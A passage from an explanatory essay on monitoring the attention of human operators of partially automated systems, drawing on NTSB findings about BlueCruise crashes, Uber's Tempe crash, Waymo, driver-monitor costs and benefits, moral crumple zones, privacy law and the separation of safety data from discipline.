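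The study measured stated intentions, however, and people who say they would take the wheel may not do it at the end of a long drive. With only two makes in each group, the owners may also have differed in ways unrelated to the steering. The percentages are also relative, so a 48 percent reduction could mean that about a quarter of the cooperative group would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the weaving pickup, if half of the other owners would have, or about one in 20, if only a tenth would have.

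Both cars in the BlueCruise crashes had cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it as intended. The driver in San Antonio was not touching the wheel, and the one in Philadelphia appeared to be resting her forearms on it. The NTSB notes that less precise steering discourages overreliance only in systems that require hands on the wheel. A hands-free car therefore loses much of this benefit and depends more on its camera.

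A more thorough redesign reverses the roles, so that the person drives and the machine catches the person's errors. Homendy cites an IIHS finding that rear-end crashes fell by half in vehicles with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Partial automation has no comparable record of reducing crashes. She also cites a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the traffic themselves.

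These results are a good reason to keep the person active where possible. Monitoring is still necessary, because people who steer for themselves also look at their phones and fall asleep. This is why Subaru's monitor works even without any automation.

### Removing the supervisor

Some developers prefer to skip the supervised stage. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Google's self-driving car project changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does all the driving except the hardest and most unexpected parts. The project became Waymo, which now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. In a 2025 paper, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and reported 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death.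 The company analysed its own record, and the result applies only where it operates, but it is substantial evidence that a car can be safe there without a supervising driver.

On this view, monitoring keeps a bad product in use longer. A company that spends its effort on keeping drivers awake may put off making a car that doesn't need a driver. In software, Anthropic similarly reduced the need for a human supervisor when it stopped relying on users to approve each command and made an automated check the default.

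The best reply is that supervised systems are already common. The NTSB cites a study that found lane centring in 54 percent of 2023 models from manufacturers that account for 80 percent of the American passenger fleet. Many of those cars will still be on the road in the late 2030s, and a safe robotaxi doesn't help their drivers. Developers also need supervisors when they test cars that are not yet safe on their own, as Uber did in Tempe. Armed forces whose policies require human judgement over the use of force cannot remove the person.

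Some supervisory work may also remain after the driver is removed. Waymo's cars can send remote staff requests for advice in confusing situations. These workers answer questions instead of watching for rare failures, so their employer should measure how quickly and accurately they respond and doesn't need to track their eyes.

### How much an imperfect monitor can help

The least disputed premise is that operators' performance varies and declines. It is harder to know whether anyone can detect the decline in time, because a camera cannot see what a driver is thinking. The NTSB separates unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from deliberate misuse, such as texting or watching videos. A camera is much better at detecting deliberate misuse, although a driver who misuses the system on purpose may also cover the camera.

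A monitor can be useful without detecting every lapse. Suppose a driver is inattentive 20 percent of the time, and catches 90 percent of the car's errors when attentive but only 10 percent when inattentive. The overall catch rate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent.

A monitor that halves the time an operator is inattentive raises the share of errors caught from 74 to 82 percent. Uncaught errors fall by nearly a third, from 26 to 18 in every 100.

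Now suppose many of the car's errors leave too little time to react, so even an attentive driver catches only 60 percent. The same monitor then raises the overall catch rate from 50 to 55 percent, which cuts uncaught errors by only a tenth. Earlier warning of the car's failures, or a slower car, would help this driver more than a better camera. A designer should therefore measure what attentive operators can catch before deciding how much a monitor is worth.

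Detection also has to lead to a useful response. A car can stop if its driver does not react, but an air defence crew under attack does not have that option.

### Whether monitoring encourages reliance

Even an effective monitor may leave people no safer if manufacturers or operators respond to it by taking more risks. If monitoring raises the share of the car's errors that drivers catch from 50 to 70 percent, the car can make two-thirds more errors with about the same number going uncaught (1.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5). A manufacturer could use that margin to sell the feature for harder roads or higher speeds. Regulators have already made a related trade-off by letting some drivers take their hands off the wheel if a camera watches their eyes.

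An automated system should have limits that do not depend on operator monitoring. BlueCruise worked at up to 113 miles per hour (182 km/h) in its hands-on mode, far above the speeds at which automatic emergency braking could be expected to prevent a crash. The NTSB asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would base the maximum speed on what the whole system can handle. Under such guidelines, a carmaker could not justify a higher speed merely by adding a camera to monitor the driver.

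The dispute over Tesla's message to drowsy drivers, "stay focused with FSD", raises the same problem. Representative Krishnamoorthi wrote in his letter about the videos of sleeping drivers, quoted by Claims Journal, that NHTSA must ensure drivers "are not encouraged to place dangerous levels of reliance" on systems that need their full attention.

One argument for the message is that a drowsy driver on a motorway cannot stop at once, and a car that keeps its lane may be safer than the driver for the next few kilometres. But a driver who is too sleepy to steer is also too sleepy to supervise, so the car would depend on the driver's supervision just when its sensors have detected evidence that the driver cannot provide it. The suggestion would be easier to defend if the car also took the driver to the nearest safe place to stop and would not drive any further. Researchers would need to compare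 crashes among drowsy drivers with the feature on and off to settle the matter.

There is less evidence on whether people relax because they know a monitor will alert them. Drivers in the month-long Tesla study found what Homendy calls "windows of opportunity" for other activities, but the study had no unmonitored group, so it cannot show whether expecting an alert made them relax.

Older experiments on accountability are more encouraging. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students in a simulated cockpit task that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors, while those accountable for other parts of the task did not improve in the same way. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, accountability imposed by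 the researchers made no difference, but pilots who felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

From December 2017, most American truck drivers had to record their working hours with electronic devices, which are harder to falsify than paper logs. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that compliance with the limits on hours improved but crashes did not fall. Inspectors cited drivers at small firms for unsafe driving, such as speeding, more often than before, possibly because the drivers were trying to make up time.

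In each of these cases people responded to what was measured, which is a reason to measure whether they catch errors where possible. A trial could test the effect of monitoring more directly by giving drivers the same car, with the alerts either on or silently recorded, and then making the car fail on a closed track.

### What monitoring costs

A camera costs little compared with a car, and it does not have to prevent many deaths to be worth the price. Cox and colleagues cite estimates that put American deaths from distraction and drowsiness at about 16,000 a year, roughly four times the official count. Suppose there are 280 million vehicles and each lasts 15 years. The deaths then come to about 0.00086 per vehicle over its lifetime. If a monitor prevents 1 percent of them, and each prevented death is worth $13 million, close to the figure American regulators use, the benefit is

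0.00086 × 0.01 × $13,000,000 ≈ $110 per vehicle.

With the official count, it would be about $27. Prevented injuries would add to both figures.

Annoyance can offset much of this benefit. If a driver gets five false alerts a month and would pay ten cents to avoid each one, the alerts cost $90 over 15 years, and more if they lead the driver to switch the system off. Among the Subaru owners in the survey, three-quarters of those who usually used the monitor wanted it in their next car, compared with 39 percent of those who used it irregularly or never. Cox and colleagues point out that drivers who get many alerts are probably the ones who would benefit most. Letting drivers switch monitoring off therefore makes it more acceptable, but some of the people who most need it may stop using it.

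### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, operators can also take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Elish calls these operators "moral crumple zones" because they protect the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers reported the accident as human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it was full. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters where the accident began.

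The rules for approving automation can have the same effect. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, much of the American coverage focused on the pilots, who had failed to recover from a stall after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Elish explains that under certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies the combination of pilot and autopilot, so when it fails, the pilot is the only part left to blame.

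Ford's response to the BlueCruise investigation relies on a similar distinction. The company told WardsAuto that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures." The car might not respond to a stationary vehicle at that speed, as Ford knew, so these crashes could happen without anything breaking. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It listed the car's inability to detect the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control as one in Philadelphia.

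These drivers only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because they bore some of the responsibility themselves. The agency found that both had an adequate opportunity to see the hazard and respond, and one was impaired by alcohol.

Monitoring could make such scapegoating easier, because it records what the operator was doing when the crash happened. Within days of the Tempe crash, websites and television channels were repeating a clip of Uber's operator looking down and then gasping. Elish describes how coverage soon treated the operator as the cause, while the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators published the first details of the software's failures two months later. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

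By contrast, the press did not report the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, until almost two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced the fault to the machine's software, and the operators largely escaped blame. This suggests that companies and police should not release footage of an operator until they can also release a record of what the machine did.

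Records can also protect operators. If a log shows that the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, nobody can fairly blame the operator for responding slowly to the warning. The San Antonio driver's gaze record counted against him, but it also exposed the weakness in Ford's monitor.

This protection depends on records of both the person and the machine. In San Antonio, the monitoring module saved the last five seconds of the driver's gaze, but the module that ran BlueCruise did not record the crash. The investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the monitor's supplier to retrieve the data. Without that help, the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on. The records the NTSB wants new Level 2 cars to keep would fill part of this gap, but an operator's lawyer would also need to know what the car had detected and how much time the driver had left to react.

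### Privacy and consent

A camera installed to detect a sleeping driver can also record private conversations, passengers and medical emergencies. Reuters reported in April 2023 that Tesla employees had shared sensitive recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Most of the examples came from outward-facing cameras, so they are better evidence of how carelessly a company's staff can treat recordings than of a problem specific to cabin cameras.

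Companies can also sell what they collect. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting data on drivers' location and behaviour, including hard braking and speeding, without adequate consent and selling it to firms that supplied data to insurers. Insurers would be at least as interested in records of how often a driver looks away from the road.

A device that monitors drivers can easily end up identifying them too. Subaru's camera can recognise a registered driver's face and adjust the seat, mirrors and climate control. According to Cox and colleagues, drivers do not have to register to use the attention monitor. But they must register to keep it off, because it turns back on at each start unless it recognises a driver who has chosen to leave it off. European rules forbid distraction warning systems from identifying drivers and limit the data they may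 keep.

Private drivers can choose another car or switch off some monitors, but an employee who refuses a camera may lose the job. In 2021 the news site Motherboard reported that drivers delivering for Amazon in the United States had to sign a consent form for cameras that used biometric data, or stop working. Such consent gives workers little protection, so the law has to limit what the employer may do even when they have signed.

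Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from the definition of emotions, citing the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An employer can therefore use a camera to detect drooping eyelids. Software meant to detect boredom or frustration would be more likely to fall under the ban, and the employer would have to show that its purpose was safety.

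Service members are in a weaker position. They cannot normally resign because they object to a sensor, and refusing an order to wear one may be an offence. Signed consent means very little under these conditions, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so their protection has to come from limits on what commanders may do with the data.

### Keeping monitoring apart from discipline

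Three kinds of safeguard are common in proposals for monitoring, and each makes a different compromise.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What remains possible | Effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing images inside the vehicle or control station | Staff and outsiders viewing the recordings | Sending out scores, such as the number of alerts per shift | Researchers see the alerts but cannot look for lapses the monitor missed |
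| Deleting data early | Later use by insurers, employers or courts | Misuse before deletion | Investigators may lose evidence, including evidence that would clear the operator |
| Keeping the data away from managers who discipline staff | Punishment for ordinary lapses | Leaks, and pressure to make exceptions | Researchers keep the data, if operators trust the promise |

Processing monitoring data locally and deleting it early suits private cars, where the system mainly needs to warn the driver. An organisation that wants to learn why its operators miss errors needs to keep some data and should keep it separate from disciplinary processes.

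Many airlines analyse data from routine flights to find common problems. The American regulator generally does not use data from these programmes to punish pilots, except for crimes or deliberate acts. American law also forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit voice recordings, although the agency may release transcripts of the relevant parts. The video of the Uber operator's face had no similar protection.

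The separation cannot be absolute, because an employer who discovers that a test driver watches television during every shift has to take that person off the road. Under a workable rule, the employer would reserve discipline for deliberate misuse and respond to fatigue or a wandering mind with rest, training or a change to the task. Tired operators who expect a reprimand will probably try to defeat the sensor, and the organisation will lose both the warning and the data.

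The US armed forces already separate some safety investigations from disciplinary ones. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements made under that promise to punish anyone. The protection also covers the investigators' deliberations but generally not factual records such as flight data. A commander could probably treat a gaze recording as a factual record, so armed forces that monitor crews would need an explicit rule on how such recordings may be used.

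### When each premise holds

How well the five premises hold depends on the task and on what the monitor measures.

| Premise | Conditions under which it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety depends on the operator | More harm would follow if the operator did nothing, and an attentive operator has time to prevent it | A driverless taxi that handles its own failures, or a warning 0.2 seconds before impact |
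| Performance varies and falls | The work includes long watches, rare errors, fatigue or growing trust in the machine | A short task in which the machine announces every problem and the operator has time to deal with it |
| The fall is measurable in time | It has a visible sign, or the organisation can safely test operators with known errors | A reviewer who studies a target file attentively and accepts a wrong conclusion |
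| A useful response exists | The operator can recover quickly, a rested colleague can take over, or the machine can stop safely | An air defence crew with seconds to decide and nobody to relieve them |
| The benefit exceeds the cost | False alerts are few, the machine meets its own safety standard, and operators can trust the limits on the data | A camera that managers use to punish tiredness or that a company uses to justify weaker automation |

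The same sensor can be justified for one purpose and not for another. A haulage company could justify using a cabin camera to detect sleep, but not to rank its drivers by how often they look away from the road.
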